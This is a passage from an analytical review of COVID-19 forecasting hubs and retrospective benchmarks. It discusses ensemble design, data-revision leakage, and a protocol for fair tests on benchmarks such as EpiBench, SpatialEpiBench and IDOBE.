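The US figure is a single result for deaths across the 50 states, while the European figure is the median of many separate results for both cases and deaths. The two ensembles were also compared with different models. The difference between 0.71 and 0.61 therefore doesn't show that the European ensemble was worse than the American one.

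How a hub combines its forecasts can matter more than which forecasts it receives. In a retrospective test, Sherratt and colleagues built ensembles from the mean and from the median of the same forecasts. For deaths one week ahead, the median ensemble's error was 0.61 times the baseline's, and the mean ensemble's was 1.81 times. The European hub used the mean until July 2021, then switched to the median because outlying forecasts had made the ensemble's intervals extremely wide.

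Longer records have also reduced an apparent disagreement between hubs. In the first part of the German and Polish study, some individual models did slightly better than the ensemble, unlike in the United States. The second part, *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (2022), followed the same protocol for another 12 weeks in early 2021. Over both periods combined, the ensemble clearly outperformed the individual models for deaths, and for cases one week ahead and, to a lesser degree, two weeks ahead. The earlier disagreement may have had more to do with the ten unusual weeks covered by the first part than with a difference between the countries.

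### How many models does an ensemble need?

Hub organizers who rely on ensembles need to know how many teams to recruit and whether to favor the best ones. Becker and colleagues studied both questions with the European hub's records. They used forecasts for Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and France to build every possible ensemble of each size from the models with enough forecasts in common. Ten models, for example, can form 210 ensembles of four. The researchers scored each ensemble with the pairwise method and compared it with an ensemble of all the available models.

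Most of the improvement came from increasing the ensemble size from two models to four. Nearly all ensembles of four or more models beat the baseline. Larger ensembles were a little more accurate and much more consistent, so it mattered less which models they contained. Part of that consistency is automatic, because large ensembles drawn from the same pool share most of their models. But the consistency also appeared among small ensembles, some of which shared no models.

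Ensembles that combined statistical models with transmission models did about as well as ensembles of a single model type, although there were few single-type ensembles to compare.

In a second test, Becker and colleagues built each week's ensemble from only the three, five, eight or ten models with the best scores over the past four weeks. These ensembles did not consistently beat an ensemble of every model, and for deaths they were more often worse. Giving the better models more weight helped little. The one clear exception, for cases in Poland, may have been chance.

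They advise collecting about four to six models and taking the unweighted median. That fits their data, but no model in the European hub was clearly poor throughout. If a hub attracted several such models, removing them might help. A hub with six teams would also have little protection against dropouts and would not be much use for comparing models.

### Are hubs comparing methods or teams?

Srivastava and colleagues developed the EpiBench platform for retrospective tests and also submitted forecasts to the US hub. They object that a hub compares teams rather than methods. A team can change its method at any time without renaming its model, and many teams adjust their forecasts by hand before submitting them.

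Suppose a team uses three methods in turn, in three equally difficult periods, and their relative WIS scores are 1.1, 0.6 and 1.0. The team's overall score is 0.9, which averages the three methods and does not describe any method that someone could run again. A researcher whose new method scores 0.8 could report beating the team, although the team's second method may be much better than the new one.

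The hubs' organizers largely confirm the problem. Cramer and colleagues note that some teams changed their models during the evaluation. Sherratt and colleagues did not record such changes. The US hub required teams to describe each model's method in fewer than 200 characters, with a longer description optional. According to the description of LNQ-ens1, its developers combined three machine learning models with weights "chosen by hand each week". Lopez and colleagues could not determine whether its success came from one of those models, its data, the manual weighting or something else.

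However, a health department that needs a forecast on Monday has to decide which published forecasts to trust, not which method to choose, and those forecasts reflect whatever the teams did by hand. A team's live record is the right evidence for that decision, and no retrospective test of its code can replace it. Srivastava and colleagues accept this, calling hub evaluations "crucial" for knowing where each team stands while an epidemic unfolds.

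In Germany and Poland, one of the more successful entries relied on human judgment. EpiExpert averaged the predictions of experts and laypeople. It did well just after trends changed, possibly because people had heard about new restrictions before their effects appeared in the counts. A comparison limited to automatic methods would have excluded it.

The objection is much stronger when a researcher wants to know what to build next. The best-performing models of US deaths included both transmission and statistical models, and only some used extra data such as mobility. Comparing them cannot show whether mobility data help, because the models also differed in many other ways. To find out, someone would have to run the same model with and without the data. The US hub did not collect such pairs of forecasts, since its purpose was to inform the response to the pandemic.

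### The cost in time

Testing a model on live forecasts is slow because each forecast can be scored only after the outcome is reported. A new model needed 47 weeks of eligible forecasts to enter the main US comparison for deaths, and by then the variant and the level of immunity could have changed. Teams also cannot test a new model live on a wave that is already over.

Thorough evaluations take even longer. Lopez and colleagues studied case forecasts that ended in December 2021, and their paper appeared on May 6, 2024, five days after the original US hub stopped accepting forecasts. Running scores are available much sooner, as the CDC's decision on case forecasts shows, but they cover fewer weeks and use counts that may still change.

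Hubs also depend on teams that have other work. The German and Polish hub limited itself to cases and deaths partly because its teams had little time, and in the first part of the study only three models provided forecasts below the national level. In the US hub, a median of 37 primary models forecast deaths each week, compared with 11 for hospital admissions. There is therefore the least evidence on forecasts of hospital admissions, which later became the main target in the United States.

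### Do the rankings last?

Leading models often did not stay ahead, which makes a ranking less useful. Cramer and colleagues divided the US death forecasts into four phases: spring 2020, summer 2020, the following winter, and the Delta wave. Only the ensemble and UMass-MechBayes ranked in the top three in three of these phases.

In Germany and Poland, weighting models by their recent scores brought no consistent benefit, and the weights changed considerably from week to week. Bracher and colleagues suggest that teams' constant updates to their models may be one reason. From February 2021, the US hub ran a second ensemble that favored models with good past scores. For cases, it did no better than the simple median. Together with the selection test by Becker and colleagues, these results suggest that a model's scores over a few weeks do little to predict its scores over the next few.

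All of these comparisons are between weeks or phases of the pandemic, not complete respiratory seasons. Rankings could be steadier now that COVID-19 waves are smaller and policies change less. But a new season can bring a new variant, different reporting rules and new versions of the models, so the model that ranked first in one season may not be the best choice for the next. The ensemble is the safer choice because it performed well across most phases, countries and outcomes.

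## Can a retrospective benchmark be made fair?

A retrospective benchmark is a fixed set of past forecasting tasks with common rules. It can test a method in minutes, then test it again with one part changed. A live hub needs months to test a model, and its records can't show whether good results came from the method or the team's skill. But the people who run a retrospective benchmark already know how the pandemic went, so the rules have to keep that knowledge out of the forecasts.

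### EpiBench: a method as a fixed function

Srivastava and colleagues designed EpiBench in 2021 to compare methods rather than teams. They define a method as a fixed function M. If Dᵢ is the data as they stood on forecast date tᵢ, the forecast for that date is

M(Dᵢ)

with no other input. The same code has to run on every date without anyone adjusting it by hand. It may not depend directly on the date either, so a developer can't use one model until September and another from then on. Any change to the code, including preprocessing, makes a new method.

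The definition is this strict because the type of a model does not determine its forecasts. Two teams can both use an SEIR model, which moves people from susceptible to exposed, infectious and recovered, but clean the data differently and fit different weeks. When the EpiBench team changed only the smoothing window of its own model, the error changed so much that many unrelated hub models had errors between those of the two versions. The error a paper reports for "an SEIR model" may therefore depend more on how the data were smoothed than on the model's SEIR structure.

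The prototype covers cases and deaths in US states and counties, one to four weeks ahead. It saves a copy of the Johns Hopkins series every day, so a researcher can run a method on the data as they stood on any date since the copies began. By the time of the paper, outside teams had contributed three methods. The developers had added several of their own and more than 30 sets of forecasts from the US hub, which they class as human expert forecasts.

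EpiBench scores every method by its mean absolute error against the latest version of the Johns Hopkins data. Using data vintages as inputs and a late version as the outcome is sound. But the latest version changes over time, so scores calculated in 2020 and 2022 may use different outcome data unless someone recalculates the older ones.

To show what the platform could do, the team combined three versions of its own model to forecast deaths in US states from July to October 2020. Each Sunday, it ran all three on that day's data. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then combined the three forecasts and the recent death counts into one forecast. The team trained it to correct the three forecasts using the last two weeks with known outcomes. For forecasts four weeks ahead, it was trained on forecasts made four and five weeks earlier.

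For forecasts four weeks ahead, the combination had a lower error than its three members. It performed about as well as the US hub's ensemble overall and beat it in the last few weeks of the test. The team concludes that a fully automatic system can match human experts, but does not claim that its own is the best.

Four months of point forecasts for one outcome support that conclusion only modestly. The team also chose the three versions and designed the combination after seeing how the forecasts had turned out. Although EpiBench's rules exclude later data, someone who knows that a wave peaked in early August can still prefer a model that levels off quickly. It is also unclear whether the random forest was trained on the outcomes as they stood each Sunday. If it was trained on the latest version, which the team used for scoring, later corrections leaked into its training.

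### A protocol for a fair test

No single source sets out a complete procedure, but the steps below combine rules that several teams have proposed or used. The example throughout is a forecast for California dated Monday, November 30, 2020.

1. Retrieve the vintage for the forecast date. This is EpiBench's rule, and it applies to every input. In *A semi-parametric, state-space compartmental model with time-dependent parameters*, O'Dea and Drake gave their model of California the cases, admissions and deaths available on each Monday from June 29, 2020, to April 26, 2021. Their model also used Google's data on the time people spent at home. Google did not revise these data but published them a few days late, so O'Dea and Drake used copies that a web archive had saved before each forecast date. Aygün and colleagues skipped this step when they used the data of May 1, 2025, for a whole season.

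2. Train only on what forecasters knew then. This includes the outcomes from which a method learns. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, by Ray, Brooks and colleagues, tests ensembles that give more weight to models with good past scores. The team calculated those scores from the counts available at the time, because the ranking of the models could "shift dramatically" after revisions. On November 30, the last complete week had ended on November 28, so the newest four-week-ahead forecasts with a known outcome were those of November 2. For foundation models, *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (2026) extends the rule to the data used in pretraining. The paper lists its pretraining collections, one of which contains weekly US COVID-19 deaths from March 2020 to early 2025. Its main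 tests use influenza-like illness, but a reader can see from the list that a model pretrained on those deaths should not be tested on a COVID-19 wave from the same years.

3. Move the forecast date forward and repeat. After November 30 comes December 7, with a new vintage and one more week of training data. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *SPATIALEPIBENCH*, apply this rule to models that use data from neighboring regions. They note that earlier studies of such models often split the data only once, into a training period and a test period. The weekday should stay the same, since Srivastava and colleagues found that their model's error could differ considerably with the day on which it made its forecasts.

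4. Fix the scoring version and the delay in advance. Under the European hub's four-week rule, an evaluator would score the week ending December 5 against the data of January 2, 2021. O'Dea and Drake used a recent version of the data for all weeks instead. They also dealt with one case of reporting drift. California's admissions first seemed to rise only because more hospitals had begun to report, so they removed the days with low coverage from both the training data and the outcomes.

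5. Align the granularity. Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *IDOBE*, a benchmark built from past outbreaks, add up daily COVID-19 cases into weeks from Sunday to Saturday. O'Dea and Drake kept a daily model but forecast weekly totals of cases and deaths, as the US hub required.

6. Score models on the forecasts they share. Ray and colleagues used the pairwise relative WIS for this. It is also needed when a retrospective model covers weeks that a live team missed.

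7. Report the results by size of revision. Bracher and Funk measured the revisions both in percent and in admissions. Both are useful, because a revision from 2 to 4 admissions is 100% but hardly affects an average WIS. In their re-analysis, a lead that grew with the revisions pointed to leakage. If a model used vintages, the same pattern may mean that it handles incomplete data well.

The Delphi group's epipredict package (cmu-delphi, 2025) can do part of the work by building forecasting models from versioned data. A researcher still has to check that the versions go back far enough.

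### What EPIFORGE adds

Readers can verify these steps only if the authors report them. EPIFORGE, the checklist by Pollett and colleagues, covers much of what they need:

| Item | What authors should report |
|---|---|
| 4 | Whether the forecasts were prospective, in real time or retrospective |
| 5 | Where the input data came from |
| 7 | How they processed the data, including outliers and missing values |
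| 10 | How they validated the model, and how many models they considered at each stage |
| 12 | How the results compare with a benchmark model, where possible |
| 13 | The horizon, and why they chose it |

Item 10 matters more now that a computer can try thousands of models. A low error is weaker evidence of forecasting skill when it is the best of 2,000 attempts than when it comes from a single attempt.

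A steering committee of six drafted 20 items, and the panel graded each from 1 to 10 in three rounds between September and December 2019. Items averaging at least 8 were kept, those below 5 were dropped, and those in between were discussed at a meeting in January 2020. The panel had done most of its work before anyone forecast COVID-19, although the guideline was not published until October 2021.

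This may be why the items on data do not require authors to date the version of the data they used. They require authors to identify the source, share the data or explain why they can't, and describe the processing. An author could test a model on the winter of 2020 with a file downloaded in 2022, share that file, and still meet all of these requirements. Authors should also give the date of each version used as input and of the version used for scoring.

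### SpatialEpiBench: moving dates, finalized data

Lyu and colleagues built SpatialEpiBench to find out whether data from neighboring regions improve forecasts. It has 11 main datasets:

| Dataset | What it measures | Frequency | Period | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILI2019 | US visits for influenza-like illness | Weekly | 2010–2019 | 3% |
| NCHSdeaths | US deaths involving pneumonia, influenza or COVID-19 | Weekly | 2020–2025 | 0% |
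| CANpositivity | Share of US COVID-19 tests that were positive | Daily | 2020–2021 | 1% |
| CHNGinpatient | COVID-related share of US hospital stays, from insurance claims | Daily | 2020–2023 | 5% |
| CHNGoutpatient | COVID-related share of US outpatient visits, from insurance claims | Daily | 2020–2023 | 5% |
| DVcli | Share of US doctor visits for COVID-like symptoms | Daily | 2020–2026 | 1% |
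| CPRadmissions | US COVID-19 admissions, from White House team reports | Daily | 2020–2023 | 0% |
| HHShosp | US COVID-19 admissions, from federal hospital reporting | Daily | 2021–2024 | 1% |
| JHUcase | US COVID-19 cases | Daily | 2020–2022 | 12% |
| CAcase | Canadian COVID-19 cases | Daily | 2020–2021 | 38% |
| AUcase | Australian COVID-19 cases | Daily | 2020–2021 | 52% |

The benchmark compares 11 models that use a map of neighboring regions against three models that forecast each region from its own past. One of these repeats the last observed value, and the other two are ARIMA and the linear model DLinear.

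Every eight observations, each trainable model starts from scratch and learns from the latest 100 observations. It uses the first 80 to fit its parameters and the last 20 to select a version, then forecasts up to four weeks ahead from each of the next eight dates. The team used the first training window to choose settings such as the size of each network and then kept them fixed, so later waves could not influence the choice.

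As in EpiCastBench, measuring history by the number of observations gives daily and weekly models very different time spans. Here, 100 observations cover 100 days of daily data or almost two years of weekly data. When the test was repeated on five datasets with 200 observations, the lowest error fell by about 10% for US cases and slightly for influenza-like illness, did not change for two datasets and rose for one. A short history therefore explains only some of the poor results.

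No method beat a baseline of repeating the last observed value in more than half of its forecasts, and almost all had a larger average error than that baseline. During outbreaks, when cases are rising and the last value should be too low, models with a map had errors up to 12% higher than the baseline's. Lyu and colleagues then added components such as weekday effects and simulated transmission. With the best combination for each model and dataset, errors fell by 9% on average, and some models beat the baseline. Lyu and colleagues describe this as an optimistic setting, because a forecaster would have had to know the best combination in advance.

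The benchmark meets the third step of the protocol but not the first. The paper states that forecasts "use only data available at the forecast origin", but this applies only to the dates of the observations, not their versions. A model that forecasts from January 10 has no count for January 11, but its count for January 10 includes later corrections. The paper's discussion acknowledges that finalized snapshots limit what the benchmark can show about revisions in real time.

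Finalized data probably also favor the baseline, even though every method receives the same corrected counts. The baseline repeats the last value, so it depends entirely on the count that revisions tend to change most. Three of the datasets come from insurance claims or similar records, which can change for months. In real time, the baseline would have done worse on them, and a model that had learned the usual reporting delays might have beaten it. The finding is more secure for the Johns Hopkins case counts, which sources revised less often.

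Smoothing also helps the baseline, which repeats the last value. The two CHNG series are seven-day trailing averages, so tomorrow's value shares six of its seven days with today's, and almost any model would struggle to beat the baseline one day ahead.

When the team left out zeros and outliers for US cases, the best versions of the models beat the baseline at nearly every horizon. Some zeros are real, but others appear because a health department published nothing that day and added the cases to a later count. Weekly totals would remove most of these false zeros, and the models might then look better.

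The 11 datasets are also far from independent, since eight of them follow the same waves in the United States. Two of those eight count hospital admissions. The result is still a serious warning for papers that report a low error for a model that uses a map but don't compare it with simply repeating the last value. It is weaker evidence about how such models would have performed in real time. The team belongs to the Delphi group, whose database stores issue dates, so it could probably rerun at least part of the benchmark with the data available at the time of each forecast.

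### IDOBE: training on other outbreaks

Adiga and colleagues cut long records into 10,799 outbreaks of 13 diseases. COVID-19 accounts for 981 outbreaks measured in cases and 473 in hospital admissions. A program smoothed each series and cut it at the low points. The team kept outbreaks of 8 to 52 weeks and added four weeks at each end. A model is given at least the first eight weeks and forecasts the next four, then receives one more week and forecasts again.

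IDOBE has two advantages over SpatialEpiBench. All its data are weekly, and its models give 23 quantiles, so IDOBE can calculate a weighted interval score (WIS). It divides each WIS by the actual count to make scores comparable across outbreaks of different sizes.

The main problem is that the neural networks may have trained on data from after the date of the forecast. The two statistical models train only on the earlier weeks of the outbreak they are forecasting. The nine neural networks train on 60% of all outbreaks, drawn at random regardless of date, and the team tests them on another 20%. A network may therefore have trained on New Jersey's Omicron wave before it forecasts New York's, which no forecaster could have done in December 2021.

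The cuts add two smaller leaks. Every series begins four weeks before a low point, which a live forecaster could only have identified later. The added weeks also make the end of one outbreak overlap with the start of the next. If the next outbreak is in the training set, a network may have been trained on some of the counts it has to forecast.

Most of this problem would disappear if, for each test outbreak, the networks learned only from outbreaks that ended before it began. For COVID-19, that would leave more than 8,000 outbreaks of other diseases, such as measles and polio, that were over by 2015. The rule would also suit IDOBE's purpose, which is to test how well models forecast a new disease.

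Two of the neural networks had the lowest normalized WIS over all four horizons, at 3.3, compared with 5.7 and 6.4 for the statistical models. However, a statistical model did best before the peak, which is some evidence against a large leak, since knowing how the same wave went elsewhere should help most then.

The scores themselves need checking. One of the two leading networks had an average percentage error of 61%, but its normalized WIS was more than five times as large. Under the standard formula, this could happen only if its intervals were extremely wide. The formula in the paper may instead be the cause, because it omits the usual weight from the penalty for observations that fall outside an interval. If the team's code does the same, a miss of the 98% interval counts 100 times as much as it should, and the scores aren't comparable with a hub's.

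IDOBE also has no baseline that repeats the last value. Given the results of SpatialEpiBench, such a baseline might well have beaten some of the 11 models.

### How the benchmarks compare

Two other projects from 2026 address the same problem. EpiBenchmark, by Lemaitre, Przykucki and Liu of the Atlantic Coast Center for Infectious Disease Dynamics and Analytics (ACCIDDA), is a software framework with a library of forecasting challenges. Bracher and Funk cite its version 0.0.1 as an early example of tools that retrieve a vintage of the outcome and freeze it for scoring. Freezing the outcome would solve the problem with EpiBench's scores, because all forecasts in a challenge would be scored against the same data.

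Wang, Li and Perra compare forecasting models in *From naive to foundation*. Bracher and Funk cite the paper as an example of researchers using finalized ("consolidated") data and treating this merely as a limitation. They object that many authors underestimate the resulting bias. Readers cannot tell from an acknowledged limitation whether the bias is 1% or 30%.

In the table, a dash marks a detail that Bracher and Funk do not give for these two projects.

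| Benchmark | Input data | Scoring version | Granularity | Moving forecast dates | Probabilistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EpiBench | Vintages | Latest download | Weekly | Yes | No |
| SpatialEpiBench | Finalized | Same as input | Nine daily, two weekly | Yes | No |
| IDOBE | No vintages described | Same as input | Weekly | Yes, but networks train on outbreaks of any date | Normalized WIS |
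| EpiBenchmark | – | Frozen vintage | – | – | – |
| Wang, Li and Perra | Finalized | – | – | – | – |

EpiBench, the oldest of these designs, handles input data better than the two newer ones that describe their inputs. Its task was easier, however, because it covered one disease and one data source and could save a copy of the data every day. IDOBE's records go back to 1910, and vintages may not exist for most of them.

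### Live tests or retrospective ones?

Bracher and Funk argue that benchmarking against the hubs is "best done prospectively", and that anyone who does it retrospectively has to reconstruct the real-time data carefully. The best argument for their view is that using data vintages only prevents forecasts from drawing on later revisions. Live submission also prevents researchers from choosing a method with hindsight, and foundation models from using what they learned about the test period in training.

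When many methods are tested on the same benchmark, chance also makes the best one look better than it is. If 20 methods are equally good and chance shifts each one's measured error independently, with a standard deviation of about 3%, the best will look 5.6% better than it is on average. AI systems that write forecasting programs can try far more than 20. As a precaution, when Lyu and colleagues ran one such system, TusoAI, for 24 hours, they let it improve its program only on influenza data from before 2020, then tested the result on all 11 datasets. The program was more accurate than repeating the last value on six of them.

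Unlike hubs, retrospective tests are fast, and other researchers can repeat them. The model by Srivastava and colleagues takes about four seconds to forecast all US states, so a year of weekly forecasts takes less than four minutes.

Researchers can also change one thing at a time. The European hub had switched its ensemble from the mean to the median, so Becker and colleagues rebuilt it with the median for every date when they studied the effect of ensemble size. They combined archived forecasts that had been made in real time, so hindsight could affect only the rule for combining them, which makes such studies more trustworthy than most retrospective tests.

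O'Dea and Drake concede that forecasting after the fact is less impressive, but argue that a model that forecasts well live should also do well retrospectively. If so, a model that fails on data vintages can with good reason be dropped, but one that succeeds has only earned a live trial. Their own model consistently beat the baseline in California and often came close to or beat the hub's ensemble. But during development they noticed that holidays distorted the mobility data and adjusted their method, whereas a live forecaster might have discovered the problem only after a bad forecast.

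Ray and colleagues developed their ensemble methods from July 2020 to April 2021, and by May 3, 2021 they had chosen which ones to evaluate. They left the chosen methods unchanged until March 14, 2022, and also tested some of them on European data. When they tried another variant afterwards, they reported it separately and warned readers to interpret it with caution.

It seems best to use retrospective tests for some claims and live forecasts for others. A retrospective test with data vintages is enough to show that one smoothing window works better than another in past waves, but a claim to have beaten a live ensemble needs live forecasts, because the ensemble's members had no hindsight of any kind.

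### When nobody saved the old data

Old versions of the data sometimes survive. Web archives hold copies of many public files, and O'Dea and Drake found copies of Google's mobility data there. Johns Hopkins published its counts in a public code repository, which keeps earlier versions of each file.

The hubs' forecasts also contain a partial record of the data available at the time. The median of the US hub's baseline forecast was the latest weekly count, so the archived baselines give the last count that forecasters had for each place and week. They do not give the earlier weeks of that vintage, but they are enough to sort forecasts by how much the last count was later revised.

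A dataset may lack early versions of a count even if it has a column for version dates. The sample data that ACCIDDA provides for acciddasuite, another of its packages, has a date for each version, but the first row gives New York's COVID-19 admissions for the week ending August 8, 2020, as of November 17, 2024. Hospitals had more than four years to correct that figure.

If the original versions of recent counts cannot be recovered, a researcher can leave those counts out. US death counts took about three weeks to settle on average, so a model given only counts at least four weeks old gains little from later corrections. However, it must forecast much further beyond its data than a live team did. If it still beats the live team, leakage is an unlikely explanation, but a loss shows little because the longer gap may have caused it.

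A researcher can also simulate the missing vintages. If later records show that the first count is usually 70% to 90% complete, the researcher can multiply the latest counts by random fractions in that range and run the test many times. A ranking that holds in nearly all the runs probably does not depend on the revisions. This method assumes that reporting was as complete in the test period as in the later records, which is least likely during a surge.

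If none of this is possible, researchers can still compare models with each other on finalized data, as long as every model and the baseline use the same file. They should choose sources with small revisions and not compare the results with live forecasts.
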